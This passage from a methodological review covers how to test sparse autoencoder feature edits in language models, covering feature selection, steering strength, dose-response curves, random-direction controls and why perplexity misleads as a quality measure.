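
Guo and colleagues use a measure that does depend on the target behaviour. The researcher chooses an output $F$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and computes its gradient, which gives the change in $F$ for a small change in each coordinate of the activation $\mathbf{x}$. The predicted effect of a small push along feature $i$ is

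$$\alpha_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

averaged over prompts. One backward pass per prompt, the same computation that training uses, supplies the gradient for every feature at once.

The gradient's prediction was almost exact for small pushes in all four models tested. For a push scaled to the feature's maximum activation, the prediction still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, it was wrong by more than half for most features. A gradient can therefore help to choose a feature for an edit like the Golden Gate Bridge one, but it can't predict the size of the effect.

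For ablations, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a linear prediction from the feature's correlation with the output was correct in 17–35%. Part of that gap arises because the linear prediction used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that fire earlier in the prompt. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

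They also chose sets of up to ten features using one group of prompts and ablated them on another. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, for every task in every model.

### One feature or a set

An SAE often splits a broad concept into several narrow features, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, it might represent the sea with separate features for waves, harbours and sailing. Editing only one of them may then have little effect, which is a reason to edit several together.

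Picking the highest-scoring features is not a reliable way to build the set. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, edited between 100 and 1,500 features at once, choosing those whose activations differed most between examples with and without a behaviour. As the number of features increased, success rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. They also replaced the lower half of a top-100 set with features drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random versions beat the original, though a few would be expected to do so by chance.

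Their remedy is to add features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, even if the added features have low scores. This raised the success rate by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method.

The effect of a set of edits can be hard to predict from the individual edits. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with neurons in the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The method first measures the average difference in each neuron's activation between prompts with ten solved examples of a task and prompts with none. It multiplies this difference by a gradient to predict which neurons would help most. An optimiser then repeatedly revises which neurons to edit and how strongly, accounting for the edits already made.

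The 12 tasks included naming a country's capital and translating English words into French. Editing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, raised average accuracy on new examples from 1%–28% to 86%–98%, depending on the model and the type of task. When the researchers skipped the revisions and scaled the 64 most promising neurons by one shared factor, accuracy was 53% to 74%. In one translation task, some of the 16 neurons with the best predicted effects lowered the logit of the right answer. Pairs of neurons also interacted, and worked best when each had a different strength.

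Spreading the edit over several layers helped most when it used few neurons. With 64 or more, neurons from a single layer could be enough. The method also worked for open-ended text on AxBench, where Ernst and colleagues gave it 72 examples with each concept and 72 without. But across 150 successful edits of 256 neurons each, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the edits. At least a quarter of a typical set was therefore shared by many unrelated concepts, so the concept's name would be a poor description of the whole set.

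In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) average the SAE activations over examples of a behaviour, such as finding a short path through a maze. They then shift all the features towards that average in small gradient steps, without selecting individual features.

Methods like these fit edits to examples, so they are useful to someone who wants a particular behaviour and has examples of it. To test whether a label predicts an edit's effect, a researcher should edit only the feature with that label. If a concept is split across several features, the researcher can reasonably edit a small set of them, provided they choose the features by label alone and fix their relative strengths before the test.

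### A procedure for choosing

A search over many features is likely to find some that seem to work only by chance. Suppose 10% of a model's stories mention the sea without an edit, and a researcher tries 100 features that have no effect on this, generating 20 stories with each. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one feature will produce six or more stories that mention the sea, an apparent rise from 10% to at least 30%. Searching over sets of features makes such chance results more likely because there are many more candidates. A dictionary of 16,000 features contains about 128 million pairs.

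Dividing the prompts into three groups before the search begins guards against this, with one group for choosing the concept, one for confirming the choice and one for the test. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this for features that detect relations in text. A candidate feature has to meet the requirements on both the selection and confirmation data, and the chosen feature and its cutoff then stay fixed on the held-out data. The steps for an edit could be as follows.

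1. Write down the target behaviour. List every feature whose label fits it, and record how many there are.
2. Compare each label with the feature's logit-lens tokens, and compute its output score or its gradient on the choosing prompts. Drop features that promote nothing relevant.
3. Try the remaining features on the choosing prompts at a few strengths, and pick one.
4. Repeat the edit on the confirming prompts. The effect here is a fairer basis for the predicted range, because these prompts did not help the feature to win.
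5. Fix the feature, the direction of the push, the strength and the wording of the label. Then run the edit on the test prompts and report the result along with the number of candidates.

When researchers find a feature by comparing its direction with another vector, they need to check which way to push it, because some comparisons ignore the sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which the best match for a concept pointed the opposite way. Pushing it in the assumed direction had a measured effect of exactly zero, so a working edit appeared to do nothing.

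If the researcher rewords the label after seeing the results of the trial edits, the test applies to the new wording, and the report should give both versions. If the edit fails on the test prompts, the researcher can choose another feature, but the next test needs new prompts because the old ones have influenced the choice.

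## Setting the strength and comparing with random edits

After choosing a feature, a researcher has to decide how strongly to edit it. An edit that is too weak may leave the text unchanged, and one that is too strong may make the model repeat itself. Either result can make an accurate label for the feature look wrong. The researcher also needs to compare a successful edit with random edits of the same size, because those might have had a similar effect.

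### Two scales for strength

One common scale for the strength of an edit is the feature's maximum activation. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, edited features of Gemma 3 4B at plus and minus twice their maximum activation. The other scale is the length of the residual stream vector.

That length varies widely between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average of about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, each at the layer they edited. Along a direction of length one, a strength of 10 adds a vector of length 10, which is 29% of the stream's average length in Llama but 0.6% in Qwen. They therefore tested strengths up to 1,000 in Qwen, 400 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

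Raw feature activations are no easier to compare, because some developers rescale the model's activations before training an SAE. Anthropic's method, described in its Transformer Circuits Thread, scales the activation vectors so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, they then have a typical length of 64, whatever their original scale.

If a feature's maximum activation is 30 and the stream's average length is 600, adding twice the maximum is a push of 60, or 10% of that length. The multiple of the maximum shows how far the edit goes beyond the feature's normal range, and the percentage shows how large the edit is relative to the stream. A report should give both and say which tokens the average covers. In Qwen, the average of 1,577 covers the prompt's tokens. The average for the tokens the model writes is about 840, so the same push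 is almost twice as large relative to the stream there.

Features within one model also need different strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) relates this to how close a feature's direction is to others. Steering a feature with many similar directions nearby crossed a threshold for refusing requests at a much smaller strength than steering an isolated one. Steering such a feature also pushes along the nearby directions, so a feature that is easy to steer isn't necessarily more specific.

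Using one strength for every feature therefore puts some features at a disadvantage. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does this, with a fixed strength of 5. Jørgensen and Hansen instead tried 20 strengths for each feature, with 20 responses at each. They repeatedly split the responses into four parts, picked the best strength on three and reported the score on the fourth. By their account, AxBench chose a strength on five examples, tested it on five others and used the same value for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen's approach gives a fairer estimate of what a feature can do, but different splits can pick different strengths, and a prediction about a particular edit needs a single strength.

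### The shapes a dose-response curve can take

A *dose-response curve* plots the target behaviour against the strength of the edit. It is one of the six measures in Zhang's protocol, and it shows whether a result holds at more than one strength.

In the simplest case, the target behaviour increases steadily with the strength of the edit. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports this for edits meant to produce seven types of question. The match with the intended type increased with strength for all seven, and exceeded 0.9 for four of them. However, a separate score for fluency and format fell at high strengths, which measuring only the target behaviour would miss.

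Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why many curves rise and then fall. They studied difference-in-means vectors rather than SAE features, using a simplified model in which an edit of strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha M_z$ to the logit of token $z$. The token's probability then satisfies

$$p_z(\alpha) \propto p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha M_z}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_z(\alpha) = M_z - \bar M(\alpha)$$

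where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its own $M_z$ is above this average. But the average rises with strength, because tokens with a high $M$ take up more and more of the probability. Most tokens that gain at first are eventually overtaken, and only those with the highest $M$ keep rising.

Suppose "ocean", "boat" and "table" have $M$ values of 2, 1 and 0, and starting probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. At a strength of 2, "boat" rises to 32% and "ocean" to 26%. At a strength of 4, "boat" falls back to 14% while "ocean" reaches 84%. A researcher who counted only the word "boat" would see it become more common and then less common, even though the text was increasingly about the sea.

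In the simplified model, the probability of the whole target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau tested this on real models, using eleven across all their experiments. At each strength, a judge read 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and the share containing the concept mostly followed the predicted shape. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent. Because an S-shaped curve starts almost flat, the lack of an effect at a low strength is weak evidence against a label.

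Very large strengths make the output independent of the prompt, because the model rescales the stream before computing logits and the added vector then makes up nearly all of it. For small strengths, the loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength removes about three quarters of that loss.

The table shows how to read the four main shapes.

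| Shape | What happens as the strength increases | What it says about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | The target behaviour increases and the text stays readable | Supports the label over the range tested |
| Rise and fall | The behaviour peaks and then declines | Unclear until someone reads the text beyond the peak |
| Switch | A different, coherent behaviour replaces the target | The label covers only part of the feature's effect |
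| Breakdown | The text becomes repetitive or ignores the prompt | Says little about the label at those strengths |

### A disclaimer feature that produced another voice

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for these shapes by arranging edits in a grid. Each row is for editing one feature, several features together, or a random direction, and each column is a different strength. Researchers usually check a label by editing one feature at one strength, which fills a single cell.

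They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes. Qwen and Gemma answered each prompt 100 times, and Llama 50 times. On the introspective prompts, each model had a favourite vocabulary, which for Qwen included "consciousness", "experience" and "reality". The researchers ranked SAE features by how much more active they were in answers with this vocabulary than in other answers, and kept the top 50. They then tested most of the edits on six prompts: three introspective ones, and requests for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

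One of the Qwen features was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the texts that activated it most began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen edited this feature while the model answered eight questions about its identity, 12 times each at every strength. Word variety in the table is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to the unedited answers.

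| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as degenerate | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Word variety | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The feature's label implies that raising it should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. At +500, the model instead began writing in a contemplative voice. When asked whether it was sentient, it wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". The frequency of words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. At +1000, the disclaimers were gone and the contemplative writing had become repetitive.

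The switch came with a loss of text quality. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, meaning that they repeated no five-word sequence and kept a reasonable variety of words, compared with 89 without the edit. A similar feature in Gemma gave a clearer result when pushed in the negative direction. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, while a voice that spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Word variety stayed at 0.98, and 89% of answers were intact. The new voice did not simply replace the disclaimers, since many answers contained both.

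The original label, "AI self-disclaimer", may be part of the problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave samples to language models that did not know which came from the edited model. The models described the feature as introspective reflection when given the unedited samples, and none proposed the original label. Two of them independently described it as philosophical contemplation applied to any topic when given the edited samples. But the edited samples included recipes and tyre instructions, while the unedited ones were all introspective, which may be why "any topic" appeared only in descriptions of the edited samples.

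### Two features for comparison

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also edited two other Qwen features and counted the answers that contained philosophical vocabulary. As the edit to a feature labelled "humans creating art" went from −1000 to +1000, the share of these answers rose from 0% to 10%, 50% and 99%, then fell to 92%.

A feature labelled "metaphysical questions" gave 3%, 18%, 49%, 51% and 1%. The philosophical words almost disappeared at +1000 because the text had broken down, and 89% of the answers were word loops or jumbled tokens. The last figure is therefore not evidence that the feature's effect rises and falls or acts like a switch.

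A search through all 50 features found one more candidate switch, but it turned out to be repetitive text. In Qwen, strengths high enough to change the model's voice also damaged the text, so a clean switch had little chance of appearing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore do not conclude that switches are rare.

### Three features suppressed together

The study then combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Pushing any one of them to −500 left the practical answers intact, but pushing all three to −500 at once produced text with the layout of an answer but little content. One soup recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

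One explanation is that the model can write sensible content as long as some of the three directions remain available. Another is that the combined push was simply larger. The cosines between the three directions, a measure of their overlap, are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

The joint edit at −500 is therefore a push of about 955, so the fair comparison is with a single-feature edit at −1000. At that strength, editing the philosophy feature produced placeholder text in 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the joint edit. The 95% intervals, 0.2–6.0% and 4.8–18.7%, overlap slightly.

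To test whether suppressing any three features would produce placeholders, the researchers suppressed five other sets of three with the same combined length. None of the 360 answers contained placeholders, but the share of degenerate answers ranged from 8% to 54% across the five sets, compared with 4% for the original three. The original set therefore caused an unusual kind of damage, but not more damage overall.

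The size of an edit matters in the other models too. In Llama, a joint edit at −10 made 21% of the practical answers degenerate, while a single-feature edit at −10 made none degenerate. When the researchers increased the single-feature edit to match the size of the joint edit, its figure rose to 12.5%, and the difference was no longer clear. Comparing the edits at the same nominal strength would have greatly overstated the effect of combining features.

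### A random edit of the same size and angle

A *random-direction control* repeats the edit along a direction chosen at random. If the random edit has the same effect, the result is not evidence for the feature's label. The two edits should distort the stream equally, so that the edited vectors have the same length and form the same angle with the original. Pushes of equal length may not achieve this, because pushing along the stream lengthens it without turning it, while pushing at right angles does both. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to right angles with the stream, but a feature's direction may not be.

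Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran the control for the joint edit as follows.

1. They drew 50 random directions and scaled each to length one.
2. They set the strength to −1000, roughly matching the push of 955 from the joint edit.
3. They measured the distortion. The random edits made the stream 1.58 times as long on average, and the joint edit 1.50 times. The cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.64 in both cases.
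4. They generated eight answers to each of the six prompts for every random direction, 2,400 in total. The joint edit had 12 answers per prompt, or 72.
5. They ran the same detector on all the answers. It flagged text with two or more capitalised codes in brackets, such as "(CCL)", or with expressions like "Vc. 100+".

The detector flagged 7 of the 72 joint answers (95% interval 4.8–18.7%) and 6 of the 2,400 random ones (0.1–0.5%). Several of the random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". On the soup recipe alone, it flagged 4 of 12 joint answers and 2 of 400 random ones, so the difference isn't due to the mix of prompts. The placeholder text therefore depends on the directions of the edit, not just its size.

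In Gemma, a joint edit made 58% of the practical answers degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random edits of matched size. In Llama, suppressing features, whether jointly or singly, caused more degeneration than random edits did. When the researchers raised the features instead, only the random edits triggered the detector, in 2.5% of answers.

Clamping a feature to $c$ changes its activation by $c - f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which varies from token to token, so the control should move by that same amount along the random direction at each token.

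### How many random directions to use

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, each the same length as the vector being tested, and reports effects relative to them. The average effects were stable across the five, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.20 for effects of about 5.

Five random directions can be too few to judge a single feature. If the feature's direction were no better than a random one, it would still have a one-in-six chance of beating all five. It takes 19 random directions to bring that chance down to 5%. Measuring rare outcomes also takes more samples. With five directions, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no placeholders in 240 answers, which still allowed a true rate of up to 1.6%. Using 50 directions lowered that upper limit to 0.54%.

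### Random edits are not harmless

A random direction still overlaps slightly with many features, and a large push along it disturbs them all. In the Qwen experiment, random edits reduced word variety to 0.65 of its normal level and left only 13% of the answers intact. The general detector flagged 8.5% of the answers as degenerate, twice the rate for the joint edit.

Random edits can also change what the model writes about. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that answers written under such edits included new topics, such as the philosophy of mathematics and "substitution puzzles", but mostly kept to the task. Of 40 soup recipes written under edits along five random directions, 31 still had the structure of a recipe and mentioned tomato or olive oil. A change of topic after an edit is therefore weak evidence that a concept's label is correct, unless random edits rarely lead to the same topic.

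A test therefore needs both unedited answers and random edits for comparison. Comparing with unedited answers gives the total change, including any damage, and comparing with random edits indicates how much of that change comes from the chosen direction.

### Breakdown that the usual detectors miss

Like many in this field, the general detector in the Qwen experiment used simple rules. It flagged an answer if it had fewer than 20 characters, repeated a word at least six times in a row, or contained at least 21 identical characters in a row. These rules don't catch an answer that keeps repeating the same phrases.

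Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore checked word variety in every condition they drew a conclusion from. When they raised the three Qwen features together to +500, the detector measured 0% degeneration on the practical prompts, but word variety had fallen to 0.35 of its normal level and no answer was intact. Word variety isn't sufficient by itself either. When they set the same features to −1000, variety was 0.95, but 31% of the answers were degenerate by the simple rules.

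Strong edits don't always cause this damage. Raising a Llama feature to +10 put the model's introspective vocabulary into 50–80% of the practical answers. Word variety was 1.09, slightly higher than without the edit, and 83% of the answers were intact. The researchers chose their threshold for an intact answer by inspection and have not checked it against human ratings.

They also tried scoring the edited text by its average negative log-probability per token under the unedited model, which is higher for more surprising text. Their rule for finding switches accepted only text that scored less than twice the normal value. It accepted strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", which scored only 1.3 times the normal value because repetition is easy to predict, but rejected the contemplative voice, which scored 6.8 times the normal value.

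Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that this measure tends to rate coherent text as worse than incoherent text, since the unedited model will assign low probability to a genuine change of voice. One exception is the placeholder recipes, which scored 4.4 times the normal value, so the measure detected damage that the simple rules mostly missed. The measure alone therefore can't distinguish new behaviour from nonsense when it is high, or normal text from text stuck in a loop when it is low.

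### SAEs that tolerate a wider range of strengths

The range of usable strengths depends partly on how the SAE was trained. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) observe that the subject of a text usually lasts for many tokens, while grammar changes from word to word. They therefore reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and add a training term that favours similar activations of these features on neighbouring tokens and different activations in unrelated texts.

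In one test of temporal SAEs, researchers edited 30 features in Gemma 2 2B at nine strengths from 10 to 15,000. A judge scored how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how coherent the text was. Temporal SAEs gave a better trade-off between the two than the other SAEs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries.

In one example, raising the temporal SAE's feature for medical case reports produced medical text at strengths of 6, 66 and 666. With the corresponding Matryoshka feature, the model wrote about electrons at 6 and children's urinary infections at 66, and mostly repeated digits at 666. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that being held on at every token is closer to normal for a feature trained to stay on.

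These strengths are raw activations, and the two SAEs may use different scales, so the same number may not mean the same relative change in each. The features' labels also differed between the SAEs. Still, a wide usable range helps in a test, because a small error in setting the strength is less likely to determine the result than it would be with a narrow range, like the "sweet spot" Anthropic found in a study of social bias.

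### Choosing a strength and freezing it

Trying many strengths creates the same risk as trying many features. Suppose ten strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 20 separate prompts. The best of the ten will appear to succeed about 67% of the time on average, just by chance. Using separate prompts for choosing, confirming and testing guards against this as well.

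Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the text clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. For the feature labelled "the sea" in the earlier example, invented results from 50 prompts used to choose the strength might look like this.

| Clamp, in multiples of the maximum activation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
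|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories that mention the sea | 12% | 30% | 62% | 70% | 74% | 20% |
| Word variety | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The highest share of sea stories is at five times the maximum, but half the word variety has gone by then. A rule that takes the lowest strength with at least 50% sea stories and a word variety of at least 0.9 would pick three. The full procedure could be:

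1. Record the feature's maximum activation on a named corpus and the average length of the stream at the edited layer, and express every strength in both units.
2. Write down the rule for choosing a strength, including the limits on damage.
3. Test a wide range on the choosing prompts, with zero and both directions of push. Measure the target behaviour, loops and word variety, and read some answers at every strength.
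4. Apply the rule. If it picks an isolated peak between two failures, test more strengths around it, because the peak may be chance or may not carry over to other prompts.
5. Run the chosen strength on the confirming prompts and use the result to set the predicted range.
6. Freeze the strength, its unit, the tokens to edit and the settings for generating text. Draw at least 19 random directions and match their distortion to the feature's edit without looking at the target behaviour.
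7. Run the unedited model, the feature's edit and the random edits on the test prompts, and publish the whole dose-response curve from step 3 along with the result.

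## What perplexity shows and what it misses

Testing an edit can produce thousands of edited and unedited texts to compare. Many papers report perplexity because calculating it takes only one pass through a language model and doesn't require a judge. But perplexity only measures how well a model predicts a text, so it can fall when the target behaviour hasn't changed, or stay almost the same when the text turns into nonsense.

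### The formula

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, use the standard definition. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model gives to the token at position $i$ of a text, after reading everything before it. For a text of $n$ tokens, the average cost per token $H$ and the perplexity are

$$H = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}, \qquad \text{PPL} = e^{H}$$

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which requires a probability of 100% for every token.

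The quantity $H$ is the *cross-entropy*, measured in nats per token. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%. Because different models split text into tokens differently, comparing a model with its own edited version is safer than comparing it with another model.

### Four quantities with one name

The formula doesn't specify where the text comes from or which model scores it. Papers on edits use at least four combinations.

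| Text | Scoring model | What a change can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles | Edited model | How much the edit disturbs the prediction of ordinary text |
| Fixed text that expresses the concept, and similar text that doesn't | Edited model | Whether the edit makes text about the concept more likely |
| New text from the edited model | Unedited model | How far the writing has moved from what the unedited model would produce |
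| New text from the edited model | A third model | How predictable the text is to a model that had no part in writing it |

Researchers often measure perplexity on ordinary text using WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports it for edits meant to suppress fabrication. Directions derived from the model's responses gave a perplexity of about 8 at a strength of −0.5, but 276 and 401 at −1.5. Random vectors left perplexity near its normal level. Directions derived from the end of the prompt raised it only to about 14 at −1.5, and they changed the behaviour more effectively than the response-derived directions did.

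Measuring perplexity on text about the concept tests a label more directly. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, describe an early example by Turner and colleagues, who edited a model to write about weddings. Turner and colleagues measured perplexity on texts with increasing amounts of wedding content, and counted the edit as a success if perplexity was lower than without it.

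Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, did something similar with a sparse concept, a feature related to French in Gemma 2 2B. They edited it while the model read randomly selected texts from a large training corpus. The text that gained the most probability was in French, and the one that lost the most was in Dutch. This fits the label, but the experiment was preliminary and they report only these two texts. The result also doesn't show that the edited model would answer an English question in French.

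Hao and colleagues also edited Llama 3 8B and measured its perplexity on answers generated by the unedited model. Perplexity rose on almost all topics, which they interpret as harm to the model. But a harmless edit could also raise perplexity. If the answers are ordinary samples from the unedited model, their average perplexity can only rise, because no model predicts them better than the one that generated them.

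Ardoin and colleagues treat the perplexity an unedited model assigns to an edited model's text mainly as a measure of how far the text has shifted from the original model, not of its quality. The score also depends on whether the scoring model reads the prompt. In a separate experiment without edits, they had Llama 3.1 8B summarise news articles and used its perplexity to tell its summaries from human ones. When the model also read the prompt, a randomly chosen human summary had higher perplexity than one of the model's own in 99.2% of comparisons. When it read only the summaries, the figure was 47.9%, no better than guessing.

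### When a likelier word still doesn't appear

Suppose a story could continue with "sea" or "road", and an edit raises the probability of "sea" from 40% to 48% while "road" falls from 55% to 50%. Perplexity on the word "sea" falls from 2.5 to 2.08, a drop of 17%. With *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, the model writes "road" both before and after the edit.

A smaller change in probability can have a larger effect on the output if it changes which word is most likely. If "sea" and one other word share all the probability and "sea" rises from 49% to 51%, perplexity on "sea" falls by only 4%, but greedy decoding switches to "sea".

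Sampling makes this threshold less sharp. If the program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the first edit makes "sea" appear in 48% of stories instead of 40%. But many programs exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. *Top-p sampling* with a value of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 90%, so an edit could double a word's probability from 2% to 4% without the word ever appearing.

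Pres and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their edit was meant to make the model prefer immediate rewards. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and began the answer with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". With the edit, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39% as the next token. Without it, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens, so its probability was about 0.4% or less. The edit therefore lowered the perplexity on "immediate" from roughly 250 or more to 2.6, but in the answer they show, the edited model's choice was still to wait a year.

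They conclude that researchers should look at probabilities as well as text, because a large change may not show up in a single answer. That is a good reason to record the probabilities, but they don't replace the text. Sampling many answers would reveal the tie, but with greedy decoding a user would get the same answer every time, whatever happened to the probability of "immediate".

### When a small average hides a large change

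Perplexity is an average over all tokens, whereas a judge may need only one mention of the sea to count a story as a success. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of mentioning the sea, and an edit raises this to 1%. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one mention in 100 tokens rises from

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 10\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

To see how little this changes perplexity, score the edited model's text with both the edited and the unedited model. If the edit leaves the relative probabilities within each group of tokens unchanged, the unedited model's average cost is higher by

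$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014 \text{ nats per token}$$

This makes the perplexity 1.4% higher under the unedited model than under the edited one. On a fixed text that never mentions the sea, the edit would raise perplexity by only 0.9%. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured an average rise of 6.63% on WikiText-2 for edits that had passed strict limits on lost accuracy. A researcher looking only at perplexity could easily dismiss the sea edit as having no effect, because perplexity averages the total difference of 1.4 nats over 100 tokens.

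Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that because perplexity is an average, it can be low even on a string the model gets wrong. Their model copies strings of zeros and ones, using greedy decoding and the position encodings found in most current models. If it copies every prefix of some infinite string correctly and with high confidence, then at every sufficiently long length there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though its perplexity on the correct copy is almost as low as on the prefix. If the model is completely certain about the infinite string, its perplexity on the strings it gets wrong approaches 1.

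A test on Gemma 3 4B compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability of the final one fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. The perplexities converge because perplexity averages the loss over all tokens. A token with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 nats to the total loss, but over 1,000 tokens that raises perplexity by only 0.7%.

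Averaging isn't the only problem, because perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. Veličković and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions where the model always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$. If it is right in a share $a$ of cases, its log-perplexity is

$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

When choosing between two tokens, a model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has a perplexity of 1.84. One that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a perplexity of 2.53, because errors made with such high confidence raise perplexity sharply. An edit that makes a model both more accurate and more confident can therefore make its perplexity worse.

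Researchers can avoid the averaging problem by measuring only the tokens that matter. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ in a few pivotal words and checks how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. To test an edit this way, a researcher could compare "They walked down to the sea" with "They walked down to the road" and report the change in probability at the last word. This finds effects that a whole-text average would hide, but it doesn't show which word the model would write.

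### When a loop scores better than good writing

If an edited model repeats a phrase and gives each token in the loop a probability of 95%, the perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. That is close to the best possible score and far below the perplexity of normal prose.

Fixed text also hides this kind of failure because the model never has to continue from its own output. When a model scores a Wikipedia article, it predicts each word from the correct words before it, even if it would have chosen different ones. When it writes, each word it chooses becomes part of the input for the next. An edit that makes repetition slightly more likely can therefore push the model into a loop, where each repetition makes further repetition more likely.

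A few loops can also offset a rise in perplexity in other stories. Suppose unedited stories have a perplexity of 10. After an edit, one story in ten is a loop with a perplexity of 1.05, and the other nine have a perplexity of 12.8. If all the stories are equally long, their combined perplexity is still about 10.

Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, tested whether edits could serve as a watermark for generated text and found that a near-normal average perplexity can hide repetitive outputs. He generated 600 texts of up to 150 tokens at each edit strength. One edit made Qwen3 1.7B more formal by adding a vector 60% as long as the residual stream vector. Perplexity rose to only 1.15 times its normal value, although about one text in ten had collapsed into repetition, such as "singular and singularly singular singular". The ratio may have been low because the unedited Qwen model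 scored the texts, but scoring them with Llama 3.1 8B didn't solve the problem, since it gave a ratio of 1.13.

Some weaker edits towards formal or complex language lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times its normal value. Pletenev attributes this to more generic phrasing rather than better writing. He therefore measures distortion by the absolute change in log-perplexity, so unusually predictable text also counts as distorted. The formal edit at 1.15 would still pass this test, but it is excluded by a separate rule that rejects any setting where more than 5% of the texts are empty or have fewer than half of their four-word sequences unique.

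*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that some small models repeated words such as "contentment" at low perplexity, while Qwen2.5 slipped into Chinese at a perplexity above 2,400. In GPT-2, a stronger edit raised perplexity from 29.8 to 52.1, a factor of 1.7, and the text stayed coherent. That rise was larger than the one from Pletenev's formal edit, yet the text was better, although the models and prompts were different. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measure of surprise under the unedited model likewise passed repetitive text and failed coherent text in a new voice.

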